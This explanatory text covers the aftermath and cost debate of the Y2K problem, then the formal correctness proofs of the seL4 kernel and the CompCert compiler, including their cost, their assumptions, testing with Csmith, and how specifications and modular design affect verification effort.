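Agencies also made contingency plans, usually for doing the work by hand. The federal government reported that 99% of its most important systems were ready by October 1999, up from 19% in August 1997.

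### The failures that windowing postponed

Two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, so every window covers exactly that many. The window above runs from 1950 to 2049, and gives someone born in 1948 a birth year of 2048. If the programmer lowers the dividing line from 50 to 20, the window runs from 1920 to 2019. That works for older people's records, but on 1 January 2020 the program reads the year as 1920.

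Two systems with different windows can also misread each other's dates. If one divides at 50 and the other at 30, the first sends 35 for 2035 and the second reads it as 1935. The Senate committee warned of both dangers in 2000. The trade magazine ESJ had already called windowing a "Band Aid" in *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999).

Some systems did fail on 1 January 2020. Thousands of Polish cash registers could not print receipts, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in *The Pull of the Present* (2020). Parking meters in New York, which served about 85,000 spaces, stopped taking card payments. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* quotes a programmer who blamed date windows that ended in 2019. That explanation fits the date, but the evidence for it is patchy. According to Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all*, New York's transport department said only that the payment software "was configured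 to end" in January. The video game *WWE 2K20* also stopped working that night, but it was too new to have been repaired in the 1990s. At most, its programmers had reused an old routine.

### What did it cost?

Organisations never agreed on how to count the cost. Most of these estimates come from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000):

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
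|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

Earlier forecasts had been higher. Gartner forecast $600 billion worldwide, and the software consultant Capers Jones forecast over $1.6 trillion, including more than $300 billion for lawsuits and damages.

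Not all of the spending on year 2000 repairs was extra. The Commerce Department noted that some organisations had bought new systems a little earlier than they would have anyway. Some also gained their first complete inventory, or the first documentation of an old program.

### What failed in January 2000

Willemssen's testimony to Congress on 27 January 2000 describes the most serious known failures in the United States and how people dealt with them:

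| System | What went wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station for spy satellites | It could not process the satellites' data | Used backup procedures until 3 January, with reduced capacity |
| A bank that handled Medicare payments | It could not receive payment files electronically | Sent diskettes by overnight mail; at least $50 million arrived a day late |
| Wind-shear warnings at eight sites | The system showed an error and stopped | Restarted it, which took up to 2 hours 12 minutes |
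| Card payments at over 7,000 small merchants | The software charged customers repeatedly, with over 470,000 duplicates | Cut the merchants off until they upgraded |

The wind-shear system had no backup, so its failure could have affected flights if the weather had been bad. The merchants had not installed an upgrade that the software's maker said it had announced in February 1999.

The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures around the world. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a court in South Korea issued summonses dated 1900. The committee could not check every case or show that the date had caused it. It also believed that many failures went unreported, because companies and governments gained nothing by admitting them. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of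 them.

### Was the spending needed?

The Senate committee concluded that the year 2000 repairs were worthwhile, but Quiggin calls most of them a waste. Although he accepts that a few critical systems needed thorough work, he argues that the owners of other systems should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure".

Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country, but nothing serious happened. Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were unprepared, and few reported trouble. Quiggin also argues that the lack of serious failures was predictable. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which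 implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system was known to have failed in 1999, he concludes that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. This argument is weakened because organisations had first repaired the systems that would fail earliest.

Anderson had reached a similar view before the deadline, from a survey of Cambridge University's systems. The university has more than a hundred departments and colleges, which run everything from kitchens to particle accelerators. None of the bugs found would have seriously disrupted its work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. Most of the faulty machines only needed their dates reset. Anderson also noticed that the local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England spent about a hundredth of that.

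Quiggin attributes the overspending to the incentives of the people in charge. A manager who advised waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

The other side's best argument is that late starters relied on work others had already done. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and that automatic tools had cut this to a few cents by the end. Early starters had also tested power plants, telephone systems and lifts, and found that serious faults occurred in only a few situations, so nobody had to repeat the search. Cambridge benefited in the same way, since suppliers had sent patches for its scanners and other expensive equipment that would otherwise have failed.

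The Center used this to explain why countries had spent such different amounts. But even after it adjusted for the number of automated systems, its spending index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Cheaper tools could explain much of that gap, but they could hardly explain a difference in spending between two similar water companies in one country.

Quiggin replies that if countries could rely on others' work, Australia should have done so too. That is fair advice for one country, but not every country could follow it, because somebody had to build the tools and do the first tests.

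The evidence settles part of the dispute, because it shows that small firms could mostly wait to make repairs without serious harm. The card merchants waited by accident, and card companies had corrected the vast majority of the duplicate charges by 26 January. The fears about chips were also greatly exaggerated, and a modest experiment could have shown this early. If 2% of chips had been faulty, a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 20. But a power company could not have used the sample to identify which of its own chips were faulty, so it would still have had to check the dangerous equipment.

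The evidence can't show what would have happened to the large financial and government systems without repairs, because almost all the organisations that depended on them repaired them. Even Italy repaired its critical systems. Fix on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure. Staff notice at once when a cash register won't open, but a program that miscalculates interest may run for months before anyone sees the error.

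The best evidence would be the organisations' own test records, which showed how unrepaired programs behaved with the clock set forward. Anderson complained in 1999 that many organisations had spent a fortune and refused to share their findings. About 25 years after the event, Quiggin's *Y2K* could still cite almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem had been.

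## What do the correctness proofs of seL4 and CompCert establish, and at what cost?

Unlike Astrée's proofs, a proof of functional correctness shows that a program does everything its specification requires on every input. The best-known programs with such proofs are the seL4 kernel and CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. People wrote both proofs largely by hand, and proof assistants checked every step.

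### From specification to C code

A kernel constantly has to decide which thread runs next. (A thread is one sequence of instructions for the processor to work through.) Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, use this decision to show how seL4's descriptions differ in detail:

| Level | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
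| Abstract specification | It picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable model | It searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready thread, or the idle thread if there is none |
| C code | It does the same search, with the queues stored as linked lists |
| Binary | It follows the machine instructions that the compiler GCC made from the C code |

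The idle thread is a placeholder that runs when no other thread is ready to run. Programmers wrote the executable model in Haskell, which a tool could translate for the proof assistant Isabelle. They then rewrote the model by hand in C to make it fast.

Suppose thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 3, and both are ready. Thread C has priority 9 and is still in its queue, but it is waiting for a message. The specification allows the kernel to choose A, B or the idle thread. The executable model checks C first, removes it from the queue because it isn't ready, and then chooses A. The specification allows A, so this step is correct. If the programmer had forgotten to check whether C was ready, the kernel would have switched to C, and the proof would have failed.

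This relationship is called refinement. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if everything it can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove it for every run, the team had to say which detailed states represent which abstract ones, since the specification has a set of ready threads where the model has queues. Write R(σ, s) for "the detailed state s represents the abstract state σ". The proof then shows, for every step the kernel can take:

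if R(σ, s) and the kernel goes from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

If the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after every later step.

About 80% of the effort of proving that the executable model refines the specification went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. There are more than 150 of them. One is that every link in a queue points to a real thread. The team had to prove that every operation preserves this invariant, even operations that don't change the queues, because any incorrect write to memory could break a link.

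That proof shows that the kernel's algorithms are right. The next one shows that the C code implements them correctly, without following a bad pointer or relying on behaviour that C leaves undefined. Because refinement is transitive, the C code also refines the abstract specification. The combined proof assumes that user programs may do anything with their own memory and send the kernel any request, so it covers attackers as well as honest users. It also shows that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

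### What the specification leaves open

A specification can be too weak. The one above allows the idle thread to run at any time, so a kernel that never ran anyone's program would satisfy this part of it. Heiser notes that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal. The team instead proved that it has particular properties, including integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn data without permission).

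The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the kernel. A kernel could run thread A when a secret bit is 0 and thread B when it is 1. The specification allows either choice, so this kernel refines it but still leaks the bit to anyone who sees which thread runs. The team spent 18.5 person-months replacing such free choices in the specification with fixed ones and repairing the earlier proofs, then another 20.4 on the confidentiality proof.

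### Checking what the compiler produced

The proof about seL4's C code would not guarantee the compiled kernel's behavior if GCC mistranslated the code. The seL4 team therefore used translation validation, which checks a compiler's output after each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct.

The method begins with an unusually strict kind of decompilation, in which a tool turns each function's machine instructions into a mathematical function and proves that the two agree, using a formal model of the Arm processor. Other tools put this version and the C version into a common form. Two automatic solvers then try to prove that the binary version does only what the C version allows. For loops, the tools search for points where the two versions can be matched and use induction from one such point to the next.

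At GCC's moderate optimisation setting, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that use special hardware instructions. At the higher setting, it had worked for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The moderate setting typically makes the kernel 15–25% slower. The team found no real compiler bugs this way, although it interpreted C differently from GCC in a few harmless places.

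A backdoor like Thompson's would make the check fail, since the binary would do something that the C code doesn't. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to subvert the checking tools.

The team had considered using CompCert instead. The verified kernel crashed when the team first compiled it with CompCert, because the script that joins the compiled pieces contained assumptions about GCC. That was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem would still not have applied. seL4 deliberately breaks a rule of the C standard by converting integers to memory addresses, and Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's definition of C to forbid that.

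### CompCert's theorem

Translation validation covers one program at a time. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, describes a proof about the compiler itself, which therefore covers every program that CompCert accepts. The theorem can be stated as follows, for a source program S and a compiled program C:

if CompCert compiles S to C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of C is a possible behaviour of S

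A program's observable behaviour consists of whether it finishes, the result if it does, and the sequence of its exchanges with the outside world. It doesn't include speed.

The phrase "a possible behaviour" is needed because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, the program may call either function first. If each prints its own name, the source allows "fg" or "gf", and the compiled program prints one of them. This is also refinement, with the source program as the specification.

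CompCert's theorem covers only programs that the compiler accepts, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as an always-idle kernel satisfies seL4's scheduling rule. Leroy treats the range of programs that CompCert accepts as a matter of quality, separate from correctness. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the source program writes outside an array. The formal model assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem doesn't rule out running out of stack space.

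CompCert preserves mistakes too. It would compile the faulty `midpoint` correctly, and the function would go on giving wrong answers for large numbers.

### Proving the compiler one pass at a time

In 2009, CompCert translated a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass makes a small change and has its own proof. Consider a pass that replaces the division in `midpoint` with a shift:

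```c
return (low + high) / 2;     /* before the pass */
return (low + high) >> 1;    /* after the pass  */
```

The proof first defines when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. Here, the states match when both programs are at the same place and their variables have the same values. The proof then shows that when the old program takes a step, the new one can take steps that lead to a matching state and have the same visible effects. For this line, that requires proving that the shift and the division always give the same result.

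Some passes remove instructions, so the old program may take a step while the new one takes none. To show that this can't continue forever, the proof assigns each state a non-negative whole number that decreases whenever only the old program takes a step. The number can't decrease forever, so the new program must eventually take a step if the old one keeps running.

This argument starts from the source and shows that the compiled program can behave as the source does, while the theorem is about what the compiled program actually does. The argument is enough to prove the theorem because the compiled program is deterministic. Given the same responses from outside, it can behave in only one way, so if it can behave as the source does, it must. The proofs of the separate passes can be chained together, as in seL4.

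Leroy left some of CompCert's algorithms unproved. Deciding which variables go in which registers is a hard problem whose solutions are easy to check, so CompCert uses unproved code to find a solution and a proved checker to reject any wrong one. This is an example of translation validation used inside a verified compiler.

### How well did CompCert survive random testing?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the best independent test of CompCert's proof, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, using Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. The programs avoid behavior that C leaves undefined or unspecified, for example by including a check before each division, so they must give the same result under every correct compiler. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables.

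The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several settings, and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the majority answer showed which. In principle, most of the compilers could have made the same mistake, but the researchers never saw this happen.

In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. They found 79 in GCC, of which GCC's developers gave 25 their highest priority, and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux got this function wrong at every optimisation setting:

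```c
int foo(void)
{
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The answer should be 0, since 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled function returned 1.

Csmith also found mistranslations in CompCert, all in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the C code. Another bug was in the model of the target processor. CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction with an offset of −44,432, although the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a value below −32,768. The model omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch such values, and the assembler did catch this one.

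The optimisation passes in the middle of the compiler had none of the mistranslations that Csmith found there in every other compiler. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation anywhere in the development version of CompCert, after about six CPU-years of trying, in a passage that the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes. (A CPU-year is one processor working for a year.)

The bugs Csmith found in CompCert were all outside the proof, in code written by the same careful people as the proved passes. This is strong evidence that the proof did what it was supposed to, although Csmith can't show that the proved passes have no bugs, and it generates only certain kinds of program. CompCert should have fewer bugs than GCC anyway, because it is smaller and optimises less (Leroy found that programs compiled with it ran about 12% slower than with GCC at GCC's higher optimisation setting),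 but its size can't explain where the bugs were.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what could still go wrong despite the proof. The formal definitions of C and of each processor's instructions have to be accurate, as the PowerPC bug shows. Before the proved part begins, a preprocessor and parts of the front end have to read the program correctly. After it ends, unproved code expands some made-up instructions, such as one that sets up a function's stack space, into real ones. An ordinary assembler and linker then produce the binary.

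The guarantee also depends on the running compiler behaving like the version that was proved correct. CompCert was written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and a tool translates it into OCaml so that it can run. Neither that translation nor the OCaml compiler has been proved correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé give particular attention to the unproved helpers, such as the one that assigns registers. Rocq treats a helper as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. An OCaml function can keep state between calls and return different outputs for the same input. A proof that relies on two calls giving the same result could therefore be wrong, even though Rocq accepted every step.

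### What the proofs cost

Sources give 11, 20 or 25 person-years for seL4's first proof because they count different things. Klein and colleagues break the work down like this:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal models | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable model refines the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable model | 3 |
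| Building general tools and libraries for such proofs | 9 |

The two seL4 proofs took 11 person-years. The total rises to about 20 with the tools and models, and to 22.7 with the kernel itself. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created seL4, puts the total at about 25, including design, documentation and new research. Klein and colleagues expected that a team using the same methods on a new kernel could finish the proof in 6 person-years.

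The first seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines. Heiser counts about 8,500 lines of C, which gives roughly 24 lines of proof per line of code, while Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 lines as verified, which gives nearly 27. The proof did not cover the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It has since grown to well over a million lines, but these also cover further properties and other types of processor, so dividing that total by the size of one kernel would be misleading.

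CompCert's proof took less work than seL4's. Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years in 2009. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14% of the lines, definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%, so there were between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. This ratio is lower than seL4's partly because CompCert's developers could reason directly about a program written in Coq's own language, while the seL4 team had to connect its models to C code full of pointers. CompCert's figures leave out the unproved parts of the compiler.

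Klein and colleagues put seL4's cost, including the proof, at $362 per line of code. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of an international security standard. seL4's figure is lower, but it comes from one research project and is being compared with a rule of thumb. Heiser says such an effort is justified only for software that many systems will reuse.

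Changes to seL4 required extra proof work. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. One new feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The proof sometimes saved work, as when facts from the invariants reduced an optimisation of about 20 lines to a single line.

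### What the proofs found in seL4

Before the C proof began in earnest, testing and student projects had exposed 16 bugs in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. None of these was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already corrected the algorithms while proving the executable model. Most were typos, misreadings of the model, or code that somebody had forgotten to update, yet many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 255 when no interrupt was waiting, and the code checked for this value everywhere except one place, where it checked for zero.

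The earlier proof, which covered the executable model, led to about 500 changes to the specification and the model. About half corrected mistakes, such as missing checks on what users send to the kernel. The rest made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many simple typos had survived in a fairly well-tested model.

Later proofs about seL4 exposed more errors. The proof of a faster route for sending messages revealed a few rare cases that the programmers had handled wrongly. The checks added to fix these cases slowed a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further tuning cut that to 227. In 2026, proofs about a version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical and less important tasks share a processor, exposed some of the faults that developers fixed in the July release.

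### What seL4's proofs still assume

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* lists the assumptions behind seL4's correctness proof. The 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct, as do about 600 lines of assembly that handle entry to the kernel and direct control of the hardware. The assembly also has to correctly manage the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores for recently used data. The processor has to work as its manual describes, and nobody may overheat it or tamper with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.

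The confidentiality proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks, because the formal model has no notion of time. A program can sometimes infer another's secrets by timing its own work, for example because its memory accesses take longer after the other program has pushed its data out of the cache. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) discusses how to extend the proofs to prevent such leaks.

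The proofs also apply only to particular configurations. The list below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company that the leaders of the verification work founded:

| Configuration | What people have proved about the C code |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on one type of board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
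| 64-bit Arm | The same, with confidentiality since August 2026 |
| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness |
| Mixed-criticality version on RISC-V | Functional correctness, since June 2026 |
| One kernel shared by several processor cores | Nothing yet |

Most modern processors have several cores. Proofcraft is working on a proof for systems that run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, so that cores don't change the same kernel data at once.

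The proofs' assumptions have mattered in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw in every earlier version that affected even verified 32-bit Arm configurations. A program could ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped to an address. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor reported a fault and the system crashed. The theorem that seL4 never crashes was still valid, but one of its assumptions, that the kernel uses cache operations correctly, was false. Another flaw let one thread overwrite a register value belonging to another. The proof did not rule this out because it also assumes that the kernel switches between threads correctly.

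Flaws in unverified configurations have been worse. On 64-bit Intel processors, a malicious virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the program managing it could together run any code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had existed since version 4.0.0 in another unverified Intel configuration.

The Foundation says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. This record depends on counting the cache flaw as a failed assumption. That seems fair, since the team had named cache handling as an assumption years before anyone found the flaw, although a user whose machine crashes is affected either way.

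### What happened when people attacked seL4 systems

The best-known attack took place in 2015 as part of a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Hartnett (2016) reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* that hackers had six weeks to try to take over Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. They started with access to one part of its computer system but could not break out of it to disrupt the flight. DARPA also invited people to "steal this drone" at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

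These trials tested whole systems in which seL4 kept the parts separate, so the results can't be attributed to the kernel alone. The attackers also had limited time, and someone better prepared might have succeeded.

AI has since made such searches far more thorough. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports that one automated run, which cost $1.2 million, confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let a user gain more control of the machine than they should have. Anthropic reported issues in seL4 that developers fixed in version 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* says that release fixed unverified configurations and code outside the scope of the proofs.

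The contrast with Linux is weak evidence for the proof's value, because Linux's 948 flaws amount to only one in every 44,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would probably have none even without a proof. The flaws in seL4's own unverified code are better evidence, because the same programmers wrote that code to similar standards. The proof removed 144 bugs from the verified code, and no one has reported another there since.

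## What must be true of a program before it can be proved correct?

A correctness proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do. For a large program, a proof is practical only if people can divide the program into parts and prove each one separately. seL4 and CompCert were both planned with a proof in mind from the start. seL4's developers designed the kernel around the proof, and CompCert's developers wrote much of the compiler in a proof assistant's own language.

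### Proving one function at a time

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation for proofs about programs. P {Q} R means that if P, the precondition, is true before the code Q starts, then R, the postcondition, will be true when Q finishes. Proving that Q does finish is a separate task. If the postcondition of one piece of code is the precondition of the next, the two proofs combine into a proof about both pieces. Once someone has proved the conditions for a function, the proof of any program that calls it can rely on them.

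In 1972, David Parnas proposed dividing a program so that each module, or separately written part, hides a design decision that might change, such as how it stores its data. Other modules should depend only on its interface, which describes what it provides and how to use it.

Here are two functions with their interfaces in comments:

```c
/* requires: low <= high
   ensures:  low <= result <= high */
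unsigned midpoint(unsigned low, unsigned high)
{
    return low + (high - low) / 2;
}

/* requires: n > 0, and t has n entries
   ensures:  the result is an entry of t */
int middle_entry(const int t[], unsigned n)
{
    return t[midpoint(0, n - 1)];
}
```

This repaired `midpoint` cannot overflow as long as `low` is at most `high`, so its result always lies between the two.

The proof of `middle_entry` uses `midpoint`'s precondition and postcondition, not its code. Since `n` is at least 1, `n - 1` is at least 0, so the call meets the precondition. The postcondition then guarantees a position from 0 to `n - 1`, and `t` has an entry at each of those. If a programmer rewrites the body of `midpoint`, only the proof of `midpoint` has to change. That proof would fail for the original faulty version, because its sum can wrap round.

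This interface doesn't require the result to be halfway between the inputs, so a function that always returned `low` would satisfy it. That is enough for `middle_entry`, but not for the many binary searches that set `high` to the result and repeat. They would loop forever if the result could equal `high`, so their proofs need a stronger postcondition. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, explain that a stronger postcondition makes the callers easier to prove but the function itself harder.

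### How seL4's designers prepared for the proof

Kernel functions are harder to separate than these two because they share so much data. In a 2009 paper, Heiser and the rest of the seL4 team described the design choices that kept the proof manageable:

| Design choice | What the team no longer had to prove |
|---|---|
| Write a Haskell prototype before the C code | Most facts about the algorithms directly in C |
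| Ban pointers to local variables | That writing through a pointer leaves local variables unchanged |
| Ban calls through function pointers | What every function that such a call might reach would do |
| Use one processor core and avoid switching tasks partway through an operation | That other tasks leave a half-finished operation's data intact |
| Let user programs decide how to allocate memory | That the allocation policy makes sense |
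| Run device drivers outside the kernel, except for a timer | That the drivers work |

The Haskell code made it obvious which functions changed shared data. The team connected the prototype to a simulated computer and ran real programs on it, so designers could try out ideas before anyone wrote C. They could not use the prototype as the finished kernel, because Haskell needs supporting software much larger than seL4.

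The restrictions on concurrency removed the need for a particularly difficult kind of proof. If other code can run between two steps of an operation, the team must prove that none of it disturbs anything the second step relies on. seL4 therefore ignores interrupts, which are signals from hardware, during most of its work. Long operations check for a waiting interrupt at a few chosen points. If there is one, the kernel saves its progress, abandons the operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. The restarted operation rechecks its preconditions, so the proof doesn't depend on what happened in between.

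Moving code out of the kernel does not make that code correct. A system built on seL4 still depends on its memory allocator, but someone can verify the allocator separately.

In the 1970s, an earlier team at the University of California, Los Angeles, simplified a kernel so it could be proved correct, which made it about ten times slower. seL4 avoided this slowdown. Sending a message on an optimised route took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a similar kernel.

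Designing for proof also affects how much work later changes take. Hoare expected that a programmer could replace any subroutine with another that met the same conditions. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that real programs keep changing, and that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) says they anticipated the trouble seL4's developers would have.

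seL4's history supports both views. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and new memory structures took several months to write and one and a half to two person-years to prove, because every operation in the kernel had to preserve the new invariants. Hoare was right about changes that stay behind an interface, but many important changes do not.

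### Why larger specifications cost so much more

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from seL4 and two other projects and found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves (*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, 2015).

*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) measures the size of a statement by the number of definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those rely on, and the length of a proof by its number of lines, including the lemmas it uses. The main theorem about the invariants of seL4's specification involves 1,292 definitions, and its proof has 32,214 lines. The curve fitted to this part of seL4 predicts only about 5,900 lines for a statement with half as many definitions.

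Matichuk gives an informal reason why proof length grows quadratically. Checking n properties against k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. A program twice as long tends to have twice as many properties, so it needs about four times as much proof.

Statement size accounted for 85% of the variation in proof length in one part of seL4 but only 15% in another, where many statements mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. When the unused definitions were left out, statement size accounted for between 69% and 94% of the variation in each project. But nobody can tell which definitions a proof will use until it is written, so this better measure can't be used to predict how long a proof will be.

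The evidence is also weaker than it would be from 15,018 independent lemmas, because the measured length of a long proof includes many of the shorter proofs. The study measured lines rather than working time, although earlier research had found the two to be proportional. Fermat's Last Theorem is one obvious exception, since its statement is very short but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

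Whole systems follow the square rule only loosely. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, gives figures for several. SeKVM, a partly verified version of Linux's virtual-machine software, has 24,000 lines of proof, close to the roughly 20,000 that the rule predicts when scaled down from seL4. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has 95,000 lines, but the rule predicts only about 13,000.

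Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the rule to Linux, assuming that specifications grow in proportion to code. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4, so verifying it would take 16 million times the effort, or 128 million person-years if a kernel like seL4 takes 8. The estimate is unreliable as a forecast because it extrapolates from one small kernel and treats Linux as indivisible.

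### What dividing a program can save

If cost grows with the square of specification size, dividing a program should save a great deal. Heiser works out the ideal case. Suppose a specification of size S costs S² to verify, and someone divides it into k equal modules:

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

A 5,000-line specification would take 25 million units of effort as one piece. Ten 500-line modules would take 250,000 each, or 2.5 million in total, which is a tenth as much.

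Heiser calls this highly optimistic. The modules' interfaces need their own specifications, and someone has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should. But dividing the system can still save effort despite a lot of overhead. If the interfaces doubled the total specification to 10,000 lines, ten modules would take 10 million units, still only 40% of the original.

Heiser doubts that this could have made seL4 much cheaper, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. The designers had already moved the separable parts out of it.

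The square rule should help with those parts. Heiser's group is building LionsOS, an operating system that runs on top of seL4, and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) cites the rule as a reason for LionsOS's modular design. Most components in one example system have fewer than 500 lines of code. One network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. seL4 stops components from writing to each other's private memory, so a bug in one can't directly corrupt another's data. Heiser reports promising early trials with automatic tools, and in March 2026 he expected the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

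### Verifying code that nobody wrote for a proof

Baumann and colleagues worked on PikeOS, a commercial kernel used in aircraft, and could not change its code to suit the proof. They wrote preconditions and postconditions into the C code and used a tool called VCC to try to prove them automatically. They verified core parts of the kernel, several thousand lines including these annotations, for a single processor.

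The PikeOS verification team had little trouble with the algorithms, because the developers had kept the code simple to help with safety certification. The difficulty came from the many small functions that worked on the same data, since the right conditions for one function depended on several others. Part of the memory manager needed five lines of annotation for every line of code. The team concluded that the bottleneck was now writing specifications rather than proving them.

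PikeOS also kept changing. The researchers first tried to keep up with each new version, which took time away from the proof, and eventually settled on one.

Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, was a much larger target in the same research programme. It had about 100,000 lines of code and ran on several processor cores, and again nobody adapted the code for the proof. Baumann and colleagues report up to three lines of annotation per line of code, but they don't say how much of Hyper-V the team verified. The project is therefore poor evidence that the method works for a whole program of that size.

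SeKVM's developers reorganised existing Linux code so that a core of 3,800 lines keeps virtual machines' data separate. They verified that core and left the rest of Linux unproved. Their result shows that part of an existing program can be made provable, but only after someone redesigns the program.

AI is making the proofs themselves easier to produce. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with Isabelle's automatic tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier system had proved fewer than 10%. But the seL4 team had already stated the theorems, decided which invariants mattered and divided the argument into lemmas. Nobody has done that work for most existing programs.

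### Where specifications come from

Writing a specification is difficult even when everyone agrees on what a program is for. microkerneldude gives the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. We might require the result to be a list of the same length, in increasing order, containing only numbers from the original. A function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 meets all these conditions but is wrong. The specification must also require each number to appear as often in the result as in the original.

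For some programs, much of the specification already exists. Compiler writers can start from the language definition and the processor's manual, though they still have to turn both into mathematics. The PikeOS researchers also had a manual, but it left things out. For example, it described a call that changes a thread's priority and returns the old one. Another thread can interrupt the call and change the priority first. The returned value may then differ from what a reader of the manual would expect, and someone has to decide whether that is a bug.

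If the documents don't settle such a question, people can write the specification from the code, but they may copy the code's mistakes into it, and the proof would then confirm those mistakes. A proof checker can't catch this, so Donaldson recommends reviewing and testing specifications, including by fuzzing. A Strange Attractor cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

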